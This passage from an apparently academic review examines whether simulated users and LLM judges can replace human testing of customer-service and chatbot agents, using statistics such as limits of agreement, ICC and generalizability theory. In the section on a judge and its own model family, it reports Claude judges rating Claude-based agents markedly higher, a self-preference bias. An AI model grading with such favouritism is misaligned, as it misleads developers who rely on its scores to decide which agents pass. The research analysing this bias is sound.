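Better evidence comes from a related problem, in which the users stay out of it and only the scoring varies. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a public collection of runs in which agents carry out tasks on websites. Experts had judged whether each of 1,302 runs by four agents succeeded. Two cheaper methods had judged them too, an automatic check and a GPT-4o-mini evaluator. On average the automatic check put success 8.6 points below the experts' figure, and the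 evaluator put it 7.9 points above. Neither error was the same for every agent. Each method reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents, and the evaluator put GPT-4o first where the experts had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Evaluators can favour their own model family, though one case does not prove that this was the reason.)

The link between cheap and expert verdicts partly carried over from one agent to another. Huang used three agents to fit a formula that converted a cheap verdict into the probability that experts would judge the attempt a success, then applied it to the fourth. For both methods, and whichever agent was left out, the converted verdicts had a lower squared error against the experts' verdicts than the raw ones did. Part of this gain is almost automatic, because squared error penalises a wrong 0 or 1 more heavily than a cautious probability. The gain also does not show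 that the predicted success rate of the fourth agent was accurate enough for a pass mark. Huang warns that new models, tasks or kinds of failure would need their own evaluation.

The function f can also vary with the user. Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to correct their evaluation for each customer personality. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to fit it. When they left a personality out of the fitting, the correlation fell to 0.68, lower than with no correction.

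An anchor also depends on the mix of tasks, because H does. When Huang left out a group of tasks that one agent had not attempted and weighted the other three groups equally, the four agents stayed in the same order, but their expert-judged success rates all fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.339 to 0.300 and GPT-4o from 0.328 to 0.276. A pass mark of 0.32 would have passed both agents before the change and neither afterwards. So anchors that a company sets using returns and exchanges may not hold for billing disputes.

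Finally, the company can only estimate H from a limited trial. Suppose people try each of the 115 retail tasks once with agent D, whose true rate is 0.75. If the tasks are like independent draws from customers' requests, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 115), or 0.040. The measured rate then has about a one-in-eight chance of being 0.80 or more, in which case D would appear to pass. If E's measured rate were 0.85, the 95% margin would be about ±0.065, so the company could not conclude that E's true rate is above 0.80. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 200 conversations, or around 30 hours of people's time at the pace of the participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

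Simulated scores are noisy too, but more runs can reduce that noise cheaply. A cautious company would therefore run its human trials on a few agents near the pass mark. It would then pass a new agent only if its simulated score was clearly above that of an agent whose score in human trials had a margin of error entirely above 0.80.

### Statistics for order and statistics for agreement

Researchers who compare simulated scores with human ones usually report a correlation, and whether the problem shows can depend on which one they choose. Spearman's rank correlation compares the agents' places in the two rankings. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both correlations equal 1 for the lenient and the harsh simulator, because each simulator puts all ten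 pairs in the right order. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves as well as their order, but it does not change if a constant is added to every score or every score is multiplied by the same positive number. It is 0.9997 between the human scores and the lenient simulator's.

In the 1980s, the medical statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman objected to using correlation to decide whether a new instrument could replace an old one. They proposed examining the differences between the two instruments' readings. Their *limits of agreement* are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normally distributed.

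For the lenient simulator, the simulated rates exceed the human ones by 0.17, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.08. The mean is 0.128 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the limits are 0.06 and 0.20. For the harsh simulator, the differences are −0.15, −0.17, −0.18, −0.17 and −0.15. The mean is −0.164 and the standard deviation is 0.013, so the limits are −0.19 and −0.14.

Unlike a correlation, these limits let the company decide whether an agent passes. If a new agent's difference falls within the lenient simulator's limits, its human rate is between 0.06 and 0.20 below its simulated score. The agent would need a simulated score of almost 1.00 for the company to be confident that its human rate is at least 0.80. E scored 0.93, so the company could not tell whether it passes. With the harsh simulator, an agent passes if it scores above about 0.66 and fails if it scores below 0.61, so E passes and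 D fails. The harsh simulator's scores are further from the human rates on average, but its error is nearly constant, so it works better once the company has measured that error.

Limits from only five agents are rough. They also assume that the error does not change with the level of success. Bland and Altman recommended plotting the differences partly to check this assumption, which does not hold for the lenient simulator.

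A third approach is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which has several forms. Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong gave the usual names in 1996 to a consistency form, ICC(C,1), and an absolute-agreement form, ICC(A,1). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive both from one model. Adapted to agents, it treats the score of agent i from source j, where the source is either people or a simulator, as a sum:

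x_ij = μ + r_i + b_j + v_ij.

Here μ is the overall mean, r_i is how much better or worse the agent is than average, b_j is the general leniency or severity of the source, and v_ij is whatever remains, including any tendency of that source to favour that agent. If the variances of the last three terms are σ_r², σ_b² and σ_v², then

ICC(C,1) = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

ICC(A,1) = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_b² + σ_v²).

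The only difference is σ_b². The consistency form leaves out general leniency and the absolute form counts it as error.

With only two sources, one can estimate the three variances without much trouble. For people and the lenient simulator:

- σ_r² is the covariance of the two columns of scores, 0.0195.
- σ_v² is half the variance of the differences, 0.00122 / 2 = 0.0006.
- σ_b² is half the square of the mean difference, less σ_v² divided by the number of agents. This is 0.128² / 2 − 0.0006 / 5 = 0.0081.

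So ICC(C,1) is 0.0195 / 0.0201, or 0.97, and ICC(A,1) is 0.0195 / 0.0282, or 0.69. The table puts these beside the other statistics.

| Comparison with people | Lenient simulator | Harsh simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC(C,1), consistency | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| ICC(A,1), absolute agreement | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Limits of agreement | +0.06 to +0.20 | −0.19 to −0.14 |

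Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both consistency and absolute agreement, since a consistency value well above the absolute one points to a systematic difference between the sources. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate photographs, consistency is enough for picking out the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a score fixed in advance requires absolute agreement.

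Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that developers require an ICC(A,1) of at least 0.70 between simulated and real success rates before they trust a simulator, but acknowledges that the figure is a round-number convention. Even a high ICC(A,1) would not by itself justify using the simulator with a pass mark, because both forms of the ICC depend on how much the agents differ from one another. The variance among agents, σ_r², appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a larger value brings both ratios closer to 1 even if the simulator is no more accurate.

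Suppose the company had tested a more varied group, with human success rates of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and the lenient simulator had made the same five errors. The simulated rates would be 0.27, 0.45, 0.63, 0.81 and 0.98. The mean difference and the limits of agreement would not change, but ICC(C,1) would rise to 0.99 and ICC(A,1) to 0.91, well above Caban's threshold. At a pass mark of 0.80, the simulator would still pass two agents, while people would pass only one. If the company instead used only C, D and E, ICC(A,1) would fall to 0.56, even though the lenient simulator is closer to people for those agents than for A and B.

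*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect with another reliability coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the things they score. Zhu simulated an evaluator that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, which was Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on short science answers. The coefficient was 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality and 0.68 when they varied widely. Anyone who reports such a ratio should therefore include the spread of the agents' scores. For a pass mark, the limits of agreement are more useful because they are in the same units as the mark.

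### Relative and absolute error

Companies often use several simulators or evaluators, hoping that their errors will average out. Generalizability theory describes when this works. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and textbooks by Robert Brennan and by Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb made it standard. The theory was designed for examinations, which measure people and in which examiners are a source of error. Here, agents take the place of the people being measured, and simulators take the place of the examiners.

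The model is the same as before, except that every source j is now a simulator. Suppose n simulators test every agent and the company averages their scores. Writing b̄ for the simulators' average leniency and v̄_i for the average of the remaining terms for agent i, the agent's average score is

μ + r_i + b̄ + v̄_i.

In the theory, the agent's true value is μ + r_i, the average score it would get from all the simulators the company would have been willing to use. The observed average differs from this value by b̄ + v̄_i, which is called the *absolute error*. If the company drew its simulators at random from the acceptable ones, the variance of this error is (σ_b² + σ_v²) / n.

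Now compare two agents, i and k. The difference between their averages is

(r_i − r_k) + (v̄_i − v̄_k).

The average leniency b̄ cancels because the same simulators tested both agents, leaving each agent's *relative error*, v̄_i, with variance σ_v² / n. Very lenient simulators can therefore compare D with E accurately and still be far off on each agent's own score. In the invented scores, people put E ahead of D by 0.10, the lenient simulator by 0.07 and the harsh one by 0.12. The simulators' gaps are wrong by at most 0.03, but their scores for E are wrong by 0.08 and 0.15.

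The distinction also applies to other sources of variation, such as tasks. If some tasks are harder for every agent, their difficulty cancels out in comparisons between agents that attempt the same tasks, but it remains in the absolute error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) gives the general rule that relative error includes only the variances that involve the thing being measured, whereas absolute error also includes the others.

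Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which is again the variance among agents divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With relative error it is called the generalizability coefficient, and with absolute error it is called the index of dependability, written Φ (phi). For a single simulator, these two coefficients have the same form as ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1) respectively. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, reports both.

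Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this theory to 350,000 judgements of chatbots by language models. Part of the variance of relative error comes from particular judges favouring particular chatbots. Adding judges reduces this part but adding questions does not, so the generalizability coefficient of a single judge has a ceiling. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand treated nine judges as the acceptable ones, and 0.80 with only the six current models among them. These figures are for relative error. Φ uses absolute error, which also includes differences in judges' general severity, so its ceiling cannot be higher and will usually be lower.

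One version of Φ includes the pass mark in its formula, but it is a ratio of average squared distances from the mark, not the probability of a correct verdict. Zhu compared this index with the share of correct verdicts on answers that needed at least four, five, six or seven of ten listed points to pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right verdict on 90% to 96% of the answers, while the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. Even for verdicts with no errors, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts the choice of points as error.

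Averaging more simulators reduces absolute error relative to the average of all acceptable simulators, but that average may not match human rates. If the company averages its lenient and harsh simulators, agents A to E get 0.46, 0.54, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.82, all within 0.04 of their human rates, and only E reaches 0.80. This works because the two simulators happen to err in opposite directions by similar amounts. If the company had used two lenient simulators, the average would have been as wrong as either of them, and the company could not have told from the simulated scores which situation it was in.

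To see why, suppose every simulator makes every agent look better by the same amount, β. The average score becomes

(μ + β) + r_i + b̄ + v̄_i.

Comparing simulators cannot separate the shared bias β from μ, because the two always appear together. β cancels from every difference between two agents or two simulators, so it appears in neither the relative nor the absolute error. Liljequist and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the ICC, where adding one constant to the bias of every source leaves all the coefficients unchanged. Ten simulators could therefore agree perfectly, with Φ equal to 1, and all overstate every agent's success by 0.13.

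Simulators could realistically share such an error, because most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested as users gave the agent a higher success rate than people did. The paper concludes that when several simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but that this agreement cannot replace a check with people.

Simulators or evaluators can also share an error about one agent, which is harder to deal with because it also affects the ranking. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the ratings of four evaluators and used the average to compare pairs of agents with nearly equal verifiable rewards. The average favoured the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs, the same number as the best single evaluator, because the evaluators tended to get the same pairs wrong. In the model, an error that all the evaluators make about one agent becomes part of r_i, so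 the generalizability coefficient counts it as a real difference between agents.

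## How well simulated evaluations rank agents

So far we have assumed that the company's simulated users rank its five agents correctly. Real developers make the same assumption whenever they promote the higher-scoring of two agents. The book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) treats usefulness for comparing systems as a major criterion for validating a simulated user, but the ultimate measure it gives is how well the simulated user predicts a system's performance with real people.

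Researchers usually check a simulated ranking against a reference order, which they take to be correct. Reported agreement ranges from barely better than chance to almost perfect. It depends heavily on how different the agents were and on whether the reference order came from people or another simulation.

### Two ways of scoring the same conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on customer-service agents. They ran 14 models from six providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen) at two temperatures each. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They dropped three combinations for technical reasons, which left 25 agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and the agents produced 3,691 usable conversations on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4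 and GPT-5.5) then rated the conversations from 1 to 7, following the operations-supervisor instructions.

Each agent thus had an average rating and an average verifiable reward. Opus 4.8's ratings ranked the agents in almost the same order as the rewards, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The correlation was also 0.94 for GPT-5.4, and it was 0.92 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. A judge apparently does not have to be the best agent to rank agents well, since GPT-5.4 completed fewer of the tasks itself than Opus 4.8 did (77% against 82%). The instructions probably matter more, because the judge was told to consider whether the agent resolved the task, and ratings of satisfaction alone carried almost no information about success.

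Agreement was weaker for the airline, where Opus 4.8's correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.95 for retail. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range of ratings, which they regard as a property of the airline tasks and not a fault in the judges. Sonnet 4.5's average ratings of the agents spanned 2.0 points for the airline and 4.6 for retail, which leaves smaller differences to rank the agents by. Their explanation seems a little generous to the judges, because the agents' rewards were spread almost as widely for the airline as for retail. The judges were less sensitive to differences between the airline agents that the database check could still detect.

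The reference order in this test ranks agents by verifiable reward, which comes from the same simulated conversations that the judges read. If the simulated customer had made the task easier for one agent, both its reward and its ratings would have risen, and the correlation would have stayed high. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that a judge can replace a database check, but not that real customers would rank the agents in the same order.

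Even as a stand-in for the database check, the ranking would be awkward to use with a pass mark. Five of the 25 agents had a reward of 0.80 or more, and Opus 4.8's ratings ranked them 1st, 4th, 6th, 7th and 8th. GPT-5.4 ranked 2nd and 3rd with rewards of 0.77 and 0.74 at its two temperatures, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked 5th with 0.78. No cut-off in this order passes only the right five agents. The best one comes after 8th place and passes three agents that should fail. Some of these verdicts are doubtful, since the rewards have standard errors of about 0.03. But better anchors would not solve the problem, because the order itself is wrong around the pass mark.

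### Agents that are nearly equal

Like the ICC, a rank correlation depends heavily on which agents are in the pool. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested 12 versions of one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, four of which they had impaired with settings that cut off its replies or ended the conversation early. On this set, whether each conversation ran to its end had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward, compared with 0.80 for the judge. On the 25 ordinary agents, the correlation between completion and reward was only 0.51, because just 3.5% of their failures came from conversations that ended early.

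Most release decisions involve agents that are much closer in quality than a working agent and a crippled one. To test the judges on closer comparisons, Bodhwani and colleagues compared all 300 pairs of the 25 agents, two of which were exact ties. They called a pair close if the two rewards differed by less than 0.1, which gave 87 close pairs and 211 clearly separated ones. Opus 4.8 gave the higher rating to the agent with the lower reward in 0.9% of the separated pairs and 31% of the close ones. Random guessing would give 50%. The error rate on close pairs rose to 45% with a cutoff of 0.05 and fell to 26% with a cutoff of 0.15.

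The 31% error rate for close pairs is less precise than 87 pairs might suggest, because each agent appears in 24 pairs and the two temperature settings of one model tend to behave alike. Bodhwani and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole models instead of pairs, and got a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50%. The judge may therefore be right about nearly nine close pairs in ten, or it may do no better than chance. Close pairs are still clearly much harder for the judge than separated ones, since even the bottom of the interval is over ten times the error rate for separated pairs.

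Part of the error probably comes from the reference rewards. If two agents have rewards of 0.82 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.03, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04 when the errors are independent. The chance that the second agent is really better, and that a judge who prefers it is right, is then roughly one in eight. Bodhwani and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They compared five sets of ratings and found that 60 of the close pairs were reversed by at least one set, but only four by all five. If the rewards had been wrong and the ratings right, all five sets should have reversed the same pairs more often.

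The judges nevertheless shared enough of their errors that averaging their ratings did not help. A standard formula shows how little it can achieve. If each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the error of their average has a variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

If four judges' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 75% if the errors were uncorrelated. Bodhwani and colleagues tried 21 signals, including weighted averages of the judges, and none did better on close pairs than the best single judge.

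Only declining to rank some pairs helped. For each pair, a rule used resampling to estimate how large a gap between the two average ratings could arise by chance, and gave no verdict if the actual gap was within that range. Depending on its strictness, the rule still ranked between 31% and 49% of the close pairs, and the error rate on those fell to 14.8%. That is promising, but the numbers are small. At the lower end of the range, the rule would have ranked 27 pairs and got four wrong, which gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 6% to 32%, even if the pairs are independent. A company using the rule would also have to settle more than half of its close comparisons in some other way.

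The harm from misranking a close pair depends on the decision. By definition, choosing the worse agent in a close pair loses less than ten percentage points of success. Opus 4.8 ranked GPT-5.5 first among the 25 agents. GPT-5.5's reward was 0.84 and the highest was 0.87, so a company that used this ranking to choose the best agent would have lost three points. Misranking a close pair is more serious when a pass mark falls between the two agents.

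Simulated evaluations can sometimes rank systems well even when they are close in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) simulates the users of conversational search systems and compares the resulting ranking with one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the evaluation those systems entered. Among the six systems closest in quality, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.33 in the 2023 evaluation and 0.87 in 2024, which means the simulation reversed five of the 15 pairs in 2023 and one in 2024. Over all the systems, the 2024 correlation was 0.91. NIST's ranking is a better reference than a simulated score because it is independent of the simulation, but it does not come from people using the systems live.

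### A judge and its own model family

A judge may also favour agents built on models from its own provider. GPT-5.5 generally gave lower ratings than Opus 4.8, so directly comparing their ratings of Claude agents would not separate favouritism from this general difference. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore used a difference of differences, subtracting the gap between the two judges' ratings of all other agents from the gap for Claude agents. The result was 0.75 points on the 7-point scale. Since the overall gap was about 0.8 points, Opus 4.8 must have rated Claude agents roughly 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, and other agents only about 0.6 points higher. The same calculation with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.67 points.

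Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference by the Claude judges, but the subtraction alone cannot rule out that the OpenAI judges were unusually hard on Claude agents, or that both happened. Even so, both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave their three highest average ratings to the three OpenAI agents, which ranked third, seventh and ninth by reward.

The two judges largely agreed on the overall order of the agents despite a bias of 0.75 points, but a bias of that size could easily decide whether an agent passes. The six Claude agents had average ratings between 4.68 and 5.03, so lowering each rating by 0.75 would make all six fail at a pass mark of 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different provider to set pass marks.

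### Replacing the simulated user

The same model played the customer in all 3,691 conversations, so the ranking of the agents might have depended on that model. Bodhwani and colleagues reran the 25 agents on 114 tasks each with GPT-5.4 as the customer. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the reward was 0.93, close to the original 0.94, and they conclude that the ranking held. However, this correlation appears to come from the new conversations alone. If so, it shows that the judge works about as well with another simulated user, but it is only indirect evidence that the two simulated users would rank the agents alike.

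Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer removed about a third of the agents' successes in a separate, matched set of conversations. The mean reward fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Both simulated customers were paired with the same 12 versions of the Sonnet 4.5 agent, and the retail tasks, the six customer personalities and the database check were also the same.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this contrast into a formal pair of tests. Companion agents are chatbots that offer emotional company. Simulated users tend to be too forthcoming, so an agent can score well by asking many questions without giving the user any reason to confide in it. Liu and colleagues trained simulated users to hold back. Each has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities, and only the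 surface facts are available at first. Feelings become available if the agent accurately reflects what the user has said, and deep vulnerabilities only after further steps in a fixed order. If the agent judges or lectures, the user goes back one step.

They then compared several simulated users on 12 companion agents, with 100 user characters for each. The reference ranking came from the simulated user behind an existing leaderboard, and one judge scored every conversation. To pass, a new simulated user had to produce a ranking with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the reference, and no agent's score could change detectably.

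| Simulated user | Correlation with reference order | Shift in scores | Agents with a detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.972 | +0.521 | 12 of 12 |
| Trained model, 35 billion parameters | 0.853 | +0.022 | 0 of 12 |
| Trained model, 122 billion parameters | 0.993 | +0.032 | 0 of 12 |
| The same, trained without the disclosure rules for each item | 0.888 | +0.062 | 0 of 12 |

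GPT-5.1 raised every agent's score but moved no agent more than two places in the ranking. A pass mark carried over from the old leaderboard would have become easier to reach, and a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed. The 35-billion-parameter model left the scores almost unchanged, yet one agent moved five places. This can happen when agents' scores are close together, because changes too small to detect in any one score are enough to reorder them. Only the 122-billion-parameter model with the full training data passed the tests of both scores and ranking.

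That model's correlation of 0.993 is less remarkable than it looks. With 12 agents, it means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. When Liu and colleagues reran the reference with a new random seed, the correlation was 0.986, or two such swaps, so the new simulated user matched the old one as well as the old one matched itself. The new simulated user also follows the same design as the reference. Liu and colleagues settled on the two tests only after withdrawing an earlier conclusion, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence that the judge's scores match how people feel. Their study shows convincingly that a simulated user can match a reference on the order of agents without matching it on their scores. Because the reference is itself a simulated leaderboard, the study cannot show whether either simulated user ranks companion agents as people would.

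### When people supply the reference order

Stronger evidence comes from studies in which people used several systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, the second received a written description of the user, the third was further trained on many people's preferences, and the fourth's training also took account of the particular user's preferences. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's background and written statements.

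Kirk and colleagues estimated the strength of each chatbot with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of more than two items. People's rankings put the individually trained chatbot first, followed by the one trained on pooled preferences, the ordinary model and the one with the description. The simulation gave the same order, and the strengths estimated from it had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with those estimated from people's rankings. When GPT-4o instead ranked the chatbots from the participants' own conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two changed places. People's average ratings of those two differed by only 1.46 points out of 100, and the difference in how often people ranked them first was not statistically significant.

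The simulation was far worse at predicting individuals' rankings. Kendall's correlation between a participant's ranking and that of the simulated counterpart averaged 0.11, so they agreed on about 55% of pairs. People's own ratings and rankings from the same session had a correlation of 0.57, so human inconsistency does not explain most of the shortfall. The simulation's slight agreement with participants was enough to recover the overall order when averaged over 1,855 sessions. This is encouraging for developers who need only an average. But a random ordering of four chatbots has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, and the participants were expressing preferences about conversation, not trying to get a task done.

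Results were much poorer with more systems and a weaker simulated user. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) used 467 conversations between real people and nine film-recommendation systems. The people said afterwards whether they were satisfied or frustrated. Two simulated users then held 200 conversations with each system, except for one combination that failed to run. The study ranked the systems by how many recommendations the simulated user accepted per turn, and compared this ranking with the one based on human satisfaction. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.366 for a simulated user built on Mistral NeMo, a small language model. It was 0.143 for an older rule-based design that used the same model only to interpret and write messages.

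In Bernard and Balog's study, the same score had a correlation of 0.78 with real people's satisfaction when it was applied to their own conversations. The scoring method was therefore reasonably good, and most of the loss came from replacing the people. The Mistral NeMo user correctly put the two best systems at the top and the worst at the bottom, but among the six in between it reversed 11 of the 15 pairs and tied one. The published scores do not support well Bernard and Balog's conclusion that the simulation is a workable way to compare versions of one system. For two of the four designs that came in two versions, the simulated user ranked the version that people liked less above the other.

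Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, allow a similar separation for AI assistants. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents such as emails and blog posts. The participants rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the participants in new conversations and, in a separate role, rated the assistants. When GPT-4o played the participants using a basic prompt that asked it to reason before writing, the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for mathematics tutoring and 0.55 for document writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt also contained a profile of the participant, including details such as message length and how the person gave feedback.

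When GPT-4o rated conversations with real users, the correlations were 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Simulating the user as well therefore lowered the correlation slightly in tutoring but considerably in document writing, where users bring more of their own material and preferences.

Dou and colleagues calculated these correlations over 27 groups, each combining one of nine assistants with one level of difficulty or one type of document, so the correlations do not directly show how well the simulation ranks the assistants. A simulation that only gave lower ratings on harder problems, as people do, would still show some agreement. The profiles also came from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings, an advantage that a developer testing a new agent would not have for future users. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except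 the two weak Phi-3 models. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulated users to test 18 assistants, 17 averaged between 8.82 and 9.10 for conversations about documents, and Phi-3 Medium averaged 5.57. A simulation can do well on such a set by identifying the poor assistants, even if it cannot rank the good ones.

### Four versions of a bank's agent

None of those studies involved agents that change a customer's records. The closest comparison comes from Nubank, a bank whose customer-service agent in Brazil handles card deliveries. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of this agent, using 1,000 real customer conversations for each. They then generated 250 conversations per version with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that plans a range of customers and problems and invents the results of the agent's tool calls. Two of the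 researchers work for the company that makes Snowglobe. For comparison, the team also built a plain simulator by prompting GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-4.1-mini judged the real and simulated conversations on five pass-or-fail checks, including whether reissuing a card had failed and whether the replies were concise. Each score is the average failure rate across the five checks, so lower is better.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plain simulator |
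|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst but swapped the other two, so it ordered five of the six pairs correctly (a Kendall correlation of 0.67). The plain simulator ranked the best version last and ordered only two pairs correctly (−0.33). Both simulators had the same kinds of background information about the agent, so the difference probably comes from how Snowglobe plans its customers and keeps the invented tool results consistent. With only four versions, however, a random order would get at least five pairs right one time in six.

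Here the reference conversations come from real customers, a clear advantage over Bodhwani and colleagues' test. But a language model still produces the reference scores, so the comparison tests the simulated customers and not the judge. If GPT-4.1-mini was biased towards one version's style, it would have scored that version too highly in both the real and simulated conversations.

A simulator can rank agents fairly well and still give the wrong pass-or-fail results. If Nubank had required a failure rate of at most 0.35, only version 4 would have passed with real customers. Versions 1, 3 and 4 would have passed with Snowglobe, and none would have passed with the plain simulator. Correcting all of Snowglobe's scores by the same amount would not make them accurate, because they were almost exactly right for version 4, 0.08 too low for version 1 and 0.12 too high for version 2.

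Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulator mainly to choose candidates for live trials, a use in which ranking errors do less harm. They ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of a later agent and picked one based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After further work on its prompt, they tested it against the existing agent with real customers. The share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly. The simulation evidently helped to find a good agent, but it remains unknown whether it ranked the 29 configurations correctly, because only the chosen one had a live trial.

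## How success rates with simulated users compare with those with real people

To apply a pass mark to a simulated score, a company needs to know how much that score differs from the agent's success rate with people. Two research teams have measured this difference on τ-bench by having people play the customer. They report overall success rates and a stricter measure that compares simulated users with people separately on easy and hard tasks.

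### Outcome calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues adapted this measure, the outcome calibration error, from a standard test of forecasters. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) One sorts the tasks into bands of difficulty and finds the agent's success rate in each band, once with people and once with simulated users. The error is the weighted average size of the gaps:

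error = Σ wᵢ × |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

Hᵢ is the success rate with people in band i, Sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users in that band, and wᵢ is the band's share of the total. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same whether the simulated rate is too high or too low.

Take agent D, which succeeds with 75% of customers, and suppose that a new simulated user gives these results:

| Tasks | Share | People | Simulated user | Size of gap |
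|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The two overall success rates are equal because the simulated user makes hard tasks too hard and other tasks too easy, and these errors cancel out. The outcome calibration error is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12.

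The company would reach the right verdict on D with this mix of tasks, but might not with another. If half the tasks were hard and only a fifth were easy, D would succeed with 62% of people but only 51% of simulated users. The error gives some warning of this, and the gap between the two overall success rates can never exceed the error for the same mix of tasks.

The measure has no sign, so the company can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower the pass mark for simulated scores. Noise also increases it, because chance differences in the bands add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfect simulated user would therefore have an error above zero in a study of limited size.

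### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with four different simulated users, three times each. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a pass mark of 70%, the same agent would have passed with two of these customers and failed with the other two. The agent may have done better with Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable model or because its training data included the benchmark's tasks, but Seshadri and colleagues could not tell which.

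The human study used 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty bands. The researchers set the bands by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user and counting the successes, from zero to five. They removed the customers' names and personality cues from the instructions so that neither people nor models would act out a character. The participants lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

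The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated users. The 50.0% figure follows from taking equal numbers of tasks from the six bands. The outcome calibration error is 15.1 points, but the overall gap is only 4.8 points because errors in different directions largely cancelled out, as in the invented example.

### Does simulation make hard tasks look harder?

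Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. The agent failed every simulated run of the hardest tasks but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at them with people. On tasks where it succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people.

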